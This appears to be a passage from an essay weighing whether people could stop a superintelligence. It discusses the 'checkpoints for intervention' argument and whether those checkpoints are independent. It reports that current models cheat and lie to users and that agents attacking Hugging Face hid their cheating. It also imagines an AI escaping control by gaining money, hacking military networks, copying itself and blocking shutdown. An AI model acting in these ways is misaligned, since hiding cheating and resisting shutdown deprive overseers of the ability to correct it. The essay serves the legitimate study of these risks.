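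Developers can retrain today's models and shut them down, but this is weak evidence that people could do the same to a superintelligence, because today's models couldn't do much to prevent it. Their behaviour before anyone tries to correct them is more informative. Scher and colleagues point out that models still cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to hide their cheating. If an agent hides its cheating successfully, nobody will know there is anything to correct, so the agent doesn't need to resist.

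### How many chances would people have to intervene?

A common reply to these worries is that people would have many opportunities to stop a dangerous machine. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the straightforward answer to an all-powerful doomsday computer is "don't build one." Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice the danger and turn the computers off, though he has since become more worried about AI. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this reasoning as the "checkpoints for intervention" argument and list five checkpoints.

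| Checkpoint | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to build a superintelligence | People recognise the danger in time and cooperate |
| Keeping control of its energy, chips and other resources | It can't buy, steal or bargain for them |
| Deciding whether to automate the whole economy | People can still afford to refuse |
| Denying it access to weapons of mass destruction | It can't hack its way in or persuade someone to help |
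| Shutting it down | People notice the threat, and it can't stop them |

Swoboda and colleagues argue that only the first checkpoint comes before superintelligence exists, and they think anyone relying on the other four underestimates such a machine. It could make money in financial markets, break into military networks, and store copies of itself in many places. People might also need it too much to turn it off, as Minsky warned.

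The last checkpoint, the off switch, assumes that people could shut a superintelligence down, which is what the two sides disagree about. Withholding resources or weapons assumes the same kind of control if the machine already exists and can obtain them without permission. But the claim that a superintelligence would always get around human control also assumes what it needs to prove. If the machine were confined to a few data centres without money or outside help, intelligence alone might not be enough.

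Two of the later checkpoints could also come earlier than Swoboda and colleagues suggest. Governments can keep AI away from nuclear and biological weapons now, while AI is still too weak to take them. They can also keep people in important jobs before any system is superintelligent. Automating the economy would take years, and at first the main obstacle to stopping it would be competition between companies and countries, since the machines couldn't yet resist.

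Counting the checkpoints can make people seem safer than they are. If each of the five had an independent 50% chance of stopping a disaster, at least one would succeed 97% of the time. But the checkpoints may not be independent, since a machine able to prevent a shutdown could probably also obtain its own resources. If the last four succeed or fail together, the chance falls to 75%, the same as with two independent checkpoints.

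The first checkpoint also has problems, because developers can't always predict what a new model will be able to do, and methods for looking inside models can give plausible but misleading results. There may be no clear point at which everyone agrees that the next model would be too dangerous. Waiting periods would help by adding a checkpoint before each new model starts work on its successor. A model at that stage might be a capable researcher and still be unable to stop people from switching it off. But testers would have to find the problem within 60 or 90 days, and someone would need the authority to extend the wait.
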